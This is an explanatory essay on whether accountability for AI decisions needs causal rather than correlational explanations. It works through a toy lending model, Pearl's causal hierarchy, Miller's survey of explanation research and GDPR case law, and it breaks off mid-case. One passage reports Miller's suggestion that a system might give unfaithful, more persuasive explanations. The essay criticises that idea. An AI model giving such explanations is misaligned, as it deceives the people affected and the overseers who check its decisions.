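# Causal explanation of machine decisions and accountability: Miller's account and the argument built on it

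## What is a person asking for when they ask why a machine decided?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or recommend decisions about people. Those people, and the bodies that supervise these organizations, often want to know why a system decided as it did. A causal explanation names what brought the decision about. Many writers on AI hold that whoever is accountable for a machine's decision must give a causal explanation, and that a statistical pattern is no substitute. They often start from a definition that Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopted from earlier work: interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Here, "decision" means any output of an AI system, such as a category, a score or a chosen action.

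### One refusal, three questions

Take a small lending model. It receives three yes/no facts about each applicant:

- M: the applicant has missed a payment.
- U: the applicant uses a large share of their credit limit.
- P: the applicant lives in a certain postcode.

The model refuses the loan if the applicant has a missed payment (M) or high credit use (U), and approves it otherwise. Every application also includes the postcode (P), but the rule doesn't use it. Applicant A has M, U and P. Applicant B has M and P but not U. The model refuses both.

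In the lender's records P and M usually occur together. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the records cover 1,000 people, half of them from the postcode. Of the 500 people inside it, 400 have missed a payment, compared with 100 of the 500 outside. One person in five has high credit use, wherever they live and whatever their payment history. The rule then refuses 420 people inside the postcode (84 percent) and 180 outside (36 percent). Someone with only the records could use P to predict refusals rather well.

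Which facts go with refusal is a question about association, and P is a good answer to it.

An intervention question is about what would happen if someone set a fact to a chosen value and left everything else alone. If P is changed to "no" in all 1,000 files, the model still refuses the same 600 people. If M is changed to "no" in every file instead, it refuses only the 200 people with high credit use. So P predicts refusal, even though changing P alone in the model's input doesn't change any decisions.

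B's question is narrower than either of these. B wants to know whether the model would have approved the application it refused if some fact had been different. The answer to this counterfactual question differs between the two applicants.

| Applicant | Decision | If P were "no" | If M were "no" | If U were "no" | If M and U were both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (M, U, P) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
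| B (M, P) | refuse | refuse | approve | refuse (U is already "no") | approve |

B would not have been refused without the missed payment. No single change would have helped A, because either M or U is enough for a refusal. Yet it would be odd to say that nothing caused A's refusal. Cases like this are one reason researchers have developed formal definitions of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event.

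The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds of question in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, information from one level can answer questions at that level and below, but not above. For instance, sales records alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers may behave differently at the new price. In Miller's account, "what happened?" may need only associative reasoning, "how did it happen?" needs reasoning about interventions, and "why did it happen?" needs counterfactual reasoning as well.

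### The example as equations

These distinctions have an exact form. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as four things together: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; one function for each variable of interest, which fixes its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Write R = 1 for a refusal, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let each *e* stand for whatever in the applicant's life settled the fact in question. The lending example is then:

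- P = e_P
- M = e_M
- U = e_U
- R = 1 if M = 1 or U = 1; otherwise R = 0

In the distribution behind the figures above, e_P and e_M have the same value for 80 percent of applicants, and e_U is 1 for 20 percent, independently of the other two. The equations record the overlap between postcode and missed payments but do not explain it.

An intervention, written do(P = 0), strikes out the equation for P, puts P = 0 in its place and leaves the other equations as they were. With Pr for probability, the contrast between seeing and doing looks like this:

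- Pr(R = 1 | P = 1) = 0.84 and Pr(R = 1 | P = 0) = 0.36
- Pr(R = 1 | do(P = 1)) = Pr(R = 1 | do(P = 0)) = 0.60

The upper line compares two groups of people who differ in payment history as well as address. The lower line compares the same people under different values of P. Changing P cannot change R, because P does not appear in the equation for R.

Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with two dice, where X is their sum and Y is their difference. The chance that Y is 0 is 1 in 6, but an observer who sees that X is 2 can be certain that Y is 0, since both dice must show 1. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which is the intervention do(X = 2), the chance that Y is 0 stays at 1 in 6.

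An association can also suggest the opposite of the true effect. In another of their invented cases, 74 percent of patients who took a drug survive, against 32 percent of those who did not. But if everyone took the drug, 25 percent would survive, and if no one did, 40 percent would, so the drug does harm on average. The recorded survival rate is higher among those who took it because doctors mostly give it to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people show, and those people tend to survive anyway.

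Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sets out Pearl's three steps for computing a counterfactual: infer the background values from what actually happened, change the equation in question, and compute the result. For B, the inference gives e_M = 1, e_U = 0 and e_P = 1. Replacing the equation for M with M = 0 while keeping e_U at 0 gives R = 0, an approval. For A, the same replacement keeps e_U at 1, and R stays at 1.

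In medicine the first step is usually the obstacle, because nobody can observe all the background values or treat a dead patient again. But a lender that has kept B's inputs and the version of the model that processed them can change one entry and run the program again, provided the model involves no chance. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that this is why the causes of a computer system's decisions are easier to establish than causes in nature.

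The records alone would not be enough. If postcode and missed payments coincided perfectly, the rules "refuse if M or U" and "refuse if P or U" would refuse the same people. No amount of past data could show which rule the lender was using, but the decision on one altered file would. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the even simpler example of a function that copies its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs always match in the data, so the ignored input predicts the output without error.

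Calling a feature such as P "important" can therefore mislead. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. It may be statistically independent of the outcome, or it may add no information once the other features are known. The prediction function may not depend on it, or the outcome's distribution may stay the same under any intervention on it. In the lender's refusals, P is irrelevant in every sense but the first. One analyst could report that postcode matters and another that it does not, and both could be right about the question they had in mind.

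### Who has to answer, and to whom

Whether the lender owes B an answer at all is a matter of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a deliberately narrow definition of accountability, developed with European public bodies in mind. He defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

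A lender that published its rule on a website would be transparent, but it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody in particular could question it about B's case. Without possible consequences, an actor is only providing information, with no commitment, and is not being held to account. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman, for example, may expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure.

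In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply the definition to machine learning, where it remains to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The computer cannot be the accountable party, and they treat blaming it as one of the standard ways people escape responsibility. In the example, the accountable party is the lender, its officers or perhaps a company that sold it the model. Cooper and colleagues also argue that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, belong in the forum.

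So B is one of those who may ask, though rarely the most powerful. Bovens doubts whether panels of clients and citizens amount to full accountability, since they often cannot judge or sanction. Courts, regulators and auditors can do more, and they may want different things from the same lender:

- B wants to know what would have changed this decision.
- A civil court hearing a claim for damages may apply the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. As *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes the test, the court asks whether that is more likely than not. This too is a counterfactual question.
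- A regulator may want to know how the model would treat applicants in general if their postcodes were different, which calls for an intervention.
- An auditor looking for unequal outcomes may care about the 84 and 36 percent as they stand. If P marked a protected group, the lender's rule would fail demographic parity, a fairness criterion that Raskutti and colleagues describe as statistical independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. It would fail even though the rule never uses P.

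Counterfactuals are a somewhat natural fit for accountability because both look back. Bovens calls accountability retrospective because actors account for their conduct after the fact. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) says that interventional questions typically look ahead, while counterfactual questions look back at past events.

But the fit is not a proof, because Bovens's definition requires the actor to "explain and justify" and does not mention causes. A justification, in Miller's sense, is a case that a decision is good, and it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. The lender could justify refusing B by showing that people with missed payments often default, whatever its software had computed. Some definitions do include causes. The chapter *Introduction*, which sets out an interactionist view of accountability, quotes Olsen (2015), for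 whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Much of the dispute is about whether assigning causality is part of the idea of accountability itself or an extra demand that suits only some forums.

### The thesis in two versions

The thesis is that an account of a decision must state what caused the decision. Its defenders mean different things by this, because there are two places to look for the causes.

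On the weak version, an account must state what caused the output within the model. For B, citing the entry M = 1 would be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues likewise ask which inputs led the system to its decision. They call this a "narrow causal sense" and note that the answer need not reveal any causal relationship outside the computer. Janzing and colleagues use separate notation for a person's true features and the values that go into the algorithm. For example, if a clerk recorded a missed payment for B by mistake, the entry still caused the refusal, although B had always paid on time.

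The strong version also requires causes in the world. Suppose a factory in the postcode closed, many residents lost their income, and B missed the payment for that reason. The equation M = e_M is then incomplete, because M should depend on P. Changing the postcode in B's file would still not change the decision, but if B had lived elsewhere, B might have kept a job, paid on time and got the loan. P is therefore quite possibly a cause of the refusal in the world, even though it is not one inside the model. A lender that knows only its own software can establish only what causes the refusal inside the model.

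The strong version appears in Pearl's claim, reported in the survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), that explanation requires a causal model of the environment and is impossible at the level of association. Karimi goes further and argues that accurate and complete answers to the main questions of explainable AI require the true causal model of the system being asked about. In Karimi's account, asking why most successful applicants are men requires a causal model of the world, while asking about a network's internal workings requires one of the network. But Karimi grants that explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies.

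## What did Miller say about explanation?

Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, posted a survey of research on explanation online in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2019. Miller thought that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had long studied how people explain things to each other. The survey covered more than 250 publications from those fields and drew lessons for people who build AI systems.

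### The definition and where it came from

Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision" in one sentence of a short passage on terminology. He offers no argument for this definition and credits it to a workshop paper, Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017).

It isn't clear that Biran and Cotton put it that way. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, quote them as calling a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", through either introspection or an explanation. This differs from Miller's wording because it concerns how a system operates and mentions neither causes nor single decisions. But Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put Miller's words in quotation marks as Biran and Cotton's own definition of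 explainability. Both phrases could come from the same paper. If Miller was paraphrasing, the word "cause" may be Miller's own.

Later writers changed the wording again. The chapter *Interpretability* credits Miller with a version that has "a human" in place of "an observer". It also gives a rival definition, under which interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Someone who noticed that the lender refuses most people from one postcode would predict its decisions fairly well without knowing what caused them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Miller as one of two sources for a definition that refers only to "human comprehensibility", not to causes.

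So the definition can't support much of an argument about accountability, because it sets the meaning of a technical term that other writers define differently. Sokol and Flach complain that people in the field use "cause" too loosely. They would reserve "cause" for what someone derives from a causal model, and use "reason" when someone has only observed how a black box behaves.

### Explaining, justifying and finding causes

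Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same thing. An explanation is one way for an observer to reach understanding, and another is a model whose decisions are easy to follow in the first place.

Not everyone accepts this. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that a complex neural network is already explainable, because someone can describe the parts and activities that lead to its output, even if most people wouldn't understand the explanation. They define interpreting as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead distinguishes the terms by audience, using explainability for explanation to ordinary people and interpretability for explanation to theorists. On either view, an account that satisfies a technical auditor could be useless to applicant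 B.

Justification is separate from explanation. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), developers can justify a system that no person can interpret, for example by showing formally that its outputs are correct or optimal.

Miller also separates explanation from causal attribution, which means identifying causes. Explaining also requires choosing a few of those causes and conveying them to somebody. A developer who extracts a causal chain from a model and displays it has done the attribution but has not necessarily explained anything. Miller thought that much of the research in explainable AI stopped at attribution, and that this was often the easiest part because the causes of a model's decisions were well understood and accessible. This holds for the lending rule, but much less obviously for a large neural network.

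### What, how and why

Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, but allows that explanations can answer other questions too. Here is the survey's table of what, how and why questions and the levels of Pearl's hierarchy, with examples from the lending model added:

| Question | Reasoning | What the explainer does | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Association | Works out from observed events which unobserved events could have happened | The model refused someone from the postcode. Had they missed a payment? (Yes, in 400 of 420 cases.) |
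| How? | Intervention | Simulates a change to see if the event still happens | If M is "no" in every file, how many people does the model refuse? (200 instead of 600.) |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulates alternative causes to see if the event still happens | Would the model have approved B without the missed payment? (Yes.) |

The how-example follows Pearl's usage. Miller's own how-question is about the causes whose removal would have prevented a particular past event. This is hard to tell apart from a counterfactual.

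The table is a simple model that Miller proposes based on Pearl's work, not a result from psychology. The survey does report some experimental support for the link between causes and counterfactuals. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they judged colliding balls, and found that their gaze traced the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

### Facts and foils

The first of the survey's four main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often because they expected the other. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton.

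The right answer depends on the foil, which is often unspoken. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Under Lipton's rule, the explainer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

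Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and it doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. If the user asked why a picture was labelled a fly instead of a beetle, the number of legs would be irrelevant because both have six. The answer would be that the fly has five eyes and a beetle has two.

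Later in the dialogue, the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider". This answer cites a correlation, but it's reasonable because that pattern led the program to learn the rule. An account of causes may therefore need to include correlations.

Some of the evidence that explanations are contrastive comes from a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who showed people robots of different categories. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those describing the robots mentioned more features overall, while those explaining focused on the features that distinguished the categories.

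B's question about the loan could have several foils:

- If B asks why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, the missed payment is the answer.
- If B asks why a neighbour got a loan and B did not, the answer is whatever differs between their files. It can't be the postcode.
- If B asks why the same lender said yes last year, the answer might be that B missed the payment since then, or that the lender has changed its rule.

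A foil is an alternative outcome, such as approval. It differs from the counterfactual used to test a cause, in which the explainer imagines that the cause did not occur. Miller later formally defined contrastive explanation.

Contrast makes explaining easier, because the explainer can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share. The difficulty is finding out which foil the person asking has in mind. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because, as Lipton argues, a full answer would then have to give all the causes of P.

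Some philosophers also doubt that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that a person may want the uninterrupted chain of causes behind an event. They associate such questions with curiosity, but someone investigating a lender's conduct might well ask one.

### Which causes people pick

The second finding is that people select one or two causes out of many, and that their selection is biased. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story, a few paragraphs long, about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car. Hilton, a psychologist whose work Miller draws on heavily, later mapped the causes of the accident and found more than 20 events and 30 causes.

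In one version of the story, Mr Jones took an unusual route home, and in another he took his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being a member of his family and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo whichever of his actions was unusual in the version they had read, although they didn't just pick the least probable event. Participants asked to sympathize instead with the family of the truck's teenage driver more often undid something the driver had done.

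Hilton and Slugoski built a theory of explanation around abnormal conditions. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen in the atmosphere, but "because of faulty seals" is the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch, while most shuttles don't have faulty seals.

Miller also says that people favour explanations that cite recent events over distant ones, and actions that someone could control over events that nobody could. They also favour intentional acts. In one study, participants thought an accident on an icy road was better explained by someone spraying the road on purpose than by a storm leaving water on it.

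The preference for citing rule-breaking as a cause is especially relevant to accountability. Samland and Waldmann described a department where assistants are allowed to take pens from a cupboard but professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, leaving none. Participants rated the professor's action as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant's. When breaking a rule led to a good outcome, the gap was small. Hilton concluded that people in such studies seem to understand "cause" as "morally or institutionally responsible". If so, some people who ask a lender what caused a refusal want to know who did something wrong, which experiments on the lender's model will not show.

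Lipton also thought that people prefer causes that were necessary for the outcome. Suppose a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is the better explanation, because the beetle needed it but didn't need either mutation in particular. Applicant A is like a beetle with both mutations, since either a missed payment or high credit use would have been enough for a refusal. But none of the three facts in A's file was necessary for the refusal in the way the temperature was for the long wings.

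### Explanation as conversation

The third finding is that explanations are social. Hilton points out that the verb *explain* takes three terms, as in "someone explains something to someone." The explainer first works out why the event happened and then tries to fill a gap in the other person's knowledge. Hilton argues that because this is a conversation, it should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk. Roughly, speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear.

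Slugoski and colleagues tested this with a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report described George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to a partner, who was actually a researcher. Some believed the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to choose a cause they thought the partner had not heard about.

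The same refusal could need different explanations for different people, depending on what they already know. B may remember the missed payment but not know that a single one is enough for a refusal. An auditor may know the rule but not what is in B's file. The lender should tell B about the rule and tell the auditor about the payment.

Extra detail can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers said they had chosen the facts at random, so people had apparently assumed that anything they were told was relevant. Miller takes this as a warning that giving a full causal chain may weaken the parts that matter.

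Some later writers take mainly this social side from Miller. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) follows Miller in describing explanation as a dialogue that is contrastive, selective and social. Those three features apply to how people explain things in general, and could guide someone presenting correlations.

### Causes and probabilities

The fourth finding bears most directly on whether correlations are enough for an explanation. Miller introduces it with the words "Probabilities probably don't matter", then immediately qualifies them. Miller says that truth and likelihood are important in explanations, but that citing a statistical relationship is less effective than citing a cause. People find a statistical generalization unsatisfying unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalization itself.

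Miller takes one example from Josephson and Josephson. Someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "because someone painted it red" is a better one. But if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag, the first answer is good, because no other color was possible. Miller adds the case of a student who asks why they got 50 percent in an exam. Hearing that most students scored about the same doesn't help much.

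These examples appeal to the reader's judgment and are not experiments. The experiments that the survey describes under this heading mostly address a different question, whether people choose the most probable explanation. In one of them, Lombrozo asked people to choose between two causal explanations of a patient's symptoms, a single disease or a combination of diseases. Participants tended to prefer the single disease even when the figures made the combination more likely, unless it was much more likely. The preference was weaker when they saw how common each disease was, and weaker still when they saw the probability of the combination. So people do use probabilities, especially when they don't have to work them out.

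A study by Prasada and Dillingham comes closer. They had people judge answers to questions such as "why is this a dog?" Participants much preferred answers that cited properties a thing has because of its kind to those that cited properties merely associated with the kind. Miller's example of a merely associated property is the painted mark that beekeepers put on nearly every domesticated queen bee. The postcode in the lending example is rather like that mark. Even so, preferences about explanations of why something is a dog are only indirect evidence of what people want to hear when a bank refuses them a loan.

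The survey also points to the fate of an older theory. In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain behaviour by looking at what varies with what. Suppose a customer complains about a bank clerk. According to Kelley's covariation model, an observer would consider three things:

- **Consensus:** do other customers complain about this clerk?
- **Distinctiveness:** does this customer complain only about this clerk, or about other clerks too?
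- **Consistency:** does this customer complain about the clerk on every visit?

If everyone complains about a clerk, and one customer complains about that clerk on every visit but never about anyone else, the observer blames the clerk. If nobody else complains and the customer complains about every clerk on every visit, the observer blames the customer.

The statistical model was influential, but Miller reports that later experiments found many problems with it. People can identify a cause from a single case, with nothing to compare it to. They also use what they already know about normal conditions, which is how they can explain the loss of one shuttle without data on other launches. Most researchers no longer regard the model as a valid theory of everyday explanation, though they accept that people make some use of covariation.

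This history doesn't show that people reject correlations as evidence, or that an auditor should. Kelley's observers also named a cause, such as the clerk or the customer. The dispute was about how people find causes, and later psychologists concluded that people don't do it only by counting.

### How far the survey reaches

Miller notes that philosophers have described non-causal kinds of explanation, such as saying what a remark meant, and declares them out of scope. That is a reasonable limit for a survey, but it means the survey can't show that only causal explanations are adequate.

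Erasmus and colleagues consider four traditional accounts of explanation and argue that all of them apply to neural networks. Two of them don't require the explainer to cite causes. One derives the event from a law of nature or something like it, and the other from a statistical law that makes the event more likely. For example, a mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so on the statistical account the mutation can help explain why a patient has the disease.

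In the lending example, suppose a regularity in the lender's records counts as a statistical law. The lender could then explain why B was refused by saying that B lives in the postcode and that the model refuses 84 percent of applicants from there. This explanation has the right form, but the postcode played no part in the model's decision. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that critics blame such problems on neglecting causes, and that a causal account might help. They still insist that a bad explanation is an explanation. That may be so, but B might move house because of this one, and the same model would refuse B again.

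Miller also focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, rather than explanations of general relationships. B is asking for that kind of everyday explanation. An auditor who wants to know why refusal rates differ between two areas is asking about a general relationship, and the survey is less useful for that.

Most of the experiments are about how people explain things other than machine decisions, such as accidents, illnesses, the categories that things belong to and each other's behaviour. Because people readily attribute human traits to artificial agents, Miller expects them to want similar explanations from machines. Miller and others later tested some of these ideas on users of AI.

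Even if the expectation is correct, it concerns what people want and do, not what an institution owes them. A court or regulator should probably resist some of the habits in the survey. People choose different causes depending on which family they sympathize with, and they rate an action as more of a cause if it broke a rule. Bovens's forum, which has to judge an actor's conduct, would not want the actor to exploit those tendencies.

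The survey allows for explanations that are not faithful to the model. Miller suggests that a system could have a second, simpler model of its own decision-making, used only to produce explanations. This second model may be only an approximation, so its explanations might include a factor that the original model never used.

Miller also observes that the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, while the designer may instead want to win that person's trust. In that case, Miller writes, persuading someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, and a less likely explanation might be better if it is more convincing and leads people to act in some positive way.

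This is hard to reconcile with Grice's rule that speakers should say only what they believe, which Miller recommends for explanations by machines. It also conflicts with the definition of interpretability, because a person who accepts the wrong cause has not understood why the decision was made. A lender has an interest in making its refusals sound convincing, so anyone holding it to account needs a way to check whether the cause it gives is the true one.

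## Why would accountability need causes rather than correlations?

Miller's survey describes how people explain things to each other, and it doesn't follow that a lender owes a refused applicant the same. Anyone who thinks the lender owes a causal account needs a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. To hold someone to account for a decision is to ask whether certain factors made a difference to it.
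2. Questions about what made a difference concern interventions and counterfactuals.
3. Associations do not settle those questions, because different causal structures can produce the same data.
4. So an account of a decision must be causal.

Premise 2 is conceptual, since it gives the meaning of "made a difference". Premise 3 is mathematical, and one example is enough to prove it, though how much it matters in a given case depends on what records exist. Premise 1 is harder to classify, because Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't mention factors. It is probably best read as a claim about what courts, regulators and applicants ask for in practice, so it needs evidence.

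### What people ask for

Some of that evidence comes from Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They were a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who looked at when American law makes people explain their decisions. They found little consistency about when the law demands an explanation, but a fair amount about what the explanation has to contain. It should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the result, which means answering at least one of three questions. Here are the answers for the two refused applicants, using a neighbour from the same postcode who has no missed payments or high credit use, and whom the model approves:

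| Question | Applicant A (M, U, P) | Applicant B (M, P) |
|---|---|---|
| What were the main factors in the decision? | The missed payment and the high credit use | The missed payment |
| Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? | Not on its own. Changing both M and U would have | Yes, if the factor is M. No, if it is P |
| Why did a similar-looking case get a different decision? | The neighbour has neither M nor U | The neighbour has not missed a payment |

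For B, all three answers point to the missed payment. No single change would have altered A's refusal, so premise 1 can't rest on the but-for test alone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect to find the main factors by testing which inputs have the greatest effect, and an auditor of A's file would have to test combinations of inputs.

People ask these questions for different reasons. Society often requires decision-makers to consider some factors, such as a child's interests in a custody case, and forbids them to consider others, such as a defendant's race in a prosecution. A list of the main factors in a decision helps to check whether those rules were followed. Asking what would have changed the decision is more useful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses. Comparing similar cases tests for consistency. A bank may reasonably rely on income, but people might object if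 it relied on income much more heavily for one applicant than for another in the same position.

The group also describes three conditions under which society expects an explanation. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was a mistake must have some value, and there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. Each condition is a matter of degree, so a serious injury may justify demanding an explanation even when there is less reason to suspect a mistake.

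B easily meets the first condition, and also meets the second if the lender can correct a record or reconsider the application. The third is less certain, because B may not be surprised by the refusal if B remembers the missed payment. But if B has always paid on time and a clerk entered the missed payment by mistake, the refusal will look wrong to B, who then has a reason to ask why it happened.

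A correlation can also justify demanding an explanation. In American disputes over jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain itself. The gap between 84 and 36 percent in the lender's refusals could justify such a demand if the postcode was a proxy for a protected group, but the lender couldn't meet that demand by repeating the two percentages.

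Premise 1 is too strong as a claim about all accountability. American law doesn't make juries explain why they believed a witness. Government agencies that apply an existing policy may only have to show that a decision wasn't arbitrary, and under strict liability a manufacturer can owe damages regardless of how it reached its design decision. The premise is more plausible when someone demands an explanation of a particular decision. Even then, Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely on a handful of legal examples rather than a systematic count of what courts ask.

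### Testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues use a property they call counterfactual faithfulness to get from premise 1 to premise 2. This property reflects the expectation that an explanation is causal. If a lender tells someone they were refused because of their income, and their income then rises, they can reasonably expect the system to approve them.

They make this precise by treating an explanation as a small rule that makes its own predictions from the same input x as the model. The model outputs ŷ and the rule outputs ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ŷ and ỹ match for x and for small changes to x.

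If the lender tells B that the postcode was the reason, the corresponding rule is "refuse if P". This rule gives the right answer for B's file, but if P changes to "no", the rule approves while the model still refuses. The rule "refuse if M" does better because it matches the model on B's file and after any single change to that file. It fails if the missed payment is removed and high credit use is added, but that applicant is less like B, and the group doesn't expect an explanation to apply to very different cases.

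An auditor can test whether race affected a loan decision by changing only the race in the file and seeing if the output changes. This doesn't require opening up the model, so the lender can keep its formula secret. If race did play an improper part, the group considers that a legally sufficient explanation. The company may want to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm was to blame, but the law doesn't require that.

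The test is harder to run when the input isn't a short list of facts. To check whether a security system that uses pictures of faces discriminates by gender, you would need a second face that matched the first in every way except gender. Removing race or gender from the inputs doesn't rule out discrimination, because a system can infer them from other data, such as shopping patterns. The group therefore recommends that developers be allowed to collect data on protected traits for testing, and that they store enough information about each decision for someone to examine it later.

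### Three lenders, one set of records

Premise 3 would be easy to prove if the postcode and missed payments always coincided, but this rarely happens in real data. A more likely problem is that the records leave something out.

Suppose a regulator has everyone's postcode, credit use and decision, but not their payment history. The records show that the lender refused all 200 people with high credit use. Of the other 800, half live inside the postcode, where the lender refused 320 of 400. Outside, it refused 80 of 400. Three lenders with quite different rules could have produced those figures:

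- **Lender 1** uses the original rule. It refuses anyone with a missed payment or high credit use.
- **Lender 2** ignores payment history. It refuses everyone with high credit use. Among the rest, it refuses people inside the postcode if their application number ends in 0 to 7, and people outside if it ends in 0 or 1.
- **Lender 3** does the same as Lender 2, except that outside the postcode it refuses people whose number ends in 8 or 9.

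Assume that the final digits are spread evenly in every group. Then:

| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 | Lender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate inside and outside the postcode | 84% and 36% | 84% and 36% | 84% and 36% |
| Refusal rate if P were "no" in every file | 60% | 36% | 36% |
| Of refused people with P but not U, share approved if P were "no" | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The regulator's records are the same for all three lenders, yet the postcode makes no difference at Lender 1 and a large difference at the other two. An experiment that changed everyone's postcode would identify Lender 1, but it wouldn't distinguish Lender 2 from Lender 3 if the regulator saw only the overall refusal rates. The two lenders would still have treated some people differently. For example, Lender 2 would have refused someone inside the postcode with low credit use and a number ending in 1 wherever they lived, while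 Lender 3 would have approved them if they had lived outside it.

So premise 3 is true, but it concerns associations on their own. If the regulator obtains the payment histories and knows that Lender 1's model uses nothing except M, U and P, the records are enough to show whether the postcode affects the decision. Of the people with no missed payment and low credit use, 80 live inside the postcode and 320 outside, and the lender approved all of them. The same comparison for the other combinations of M and U also shows no effect of the postcode. The regulator has used correlations to answer a causal question, with the help of the causal assumption that no unrecorded fact influences the decision.

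### How far the argument gets

The premises support requiring an account to state a cause, but the evidence for that cause can still be statistical. Civil courts, which decide what is more likely than not, often have to rely on such evidence. The argument also needs the unstated assumption that an account must answer the question people are asking instead of giving them related information.

Statistics may be the right evidence for an accountable party to provide when the question is about many decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, and they note that some subtle discrimination shows up only in aggregate. But they say such evidence cannot "assign blame or innocence surrounding a particular decision". B could read the lender's full accuracy statistics without learning whether the missed payment affected the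 decision.

The premises also don't specify where to look for the causes. The group's test changes a system's inputs and observes the output, so it supports only the weak version of the thesis, which requires causes inside the model. Karimi's theorems concern the stronger version, which requires causes in the world.

### What European law requires

The laws most often cited for a right to an explanation don't use the word "cause", so whether they require causal explanations depends largely on how courts read them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

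For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Selbst and Powles's 2017 argument that this was the wrong question, because the regulation's rights together required explanation in practice.

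The main authority is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic involved, and the company went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

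In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the company. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this didn't let her understand how it had reached her score. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the City of Vienna refused because it thought the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

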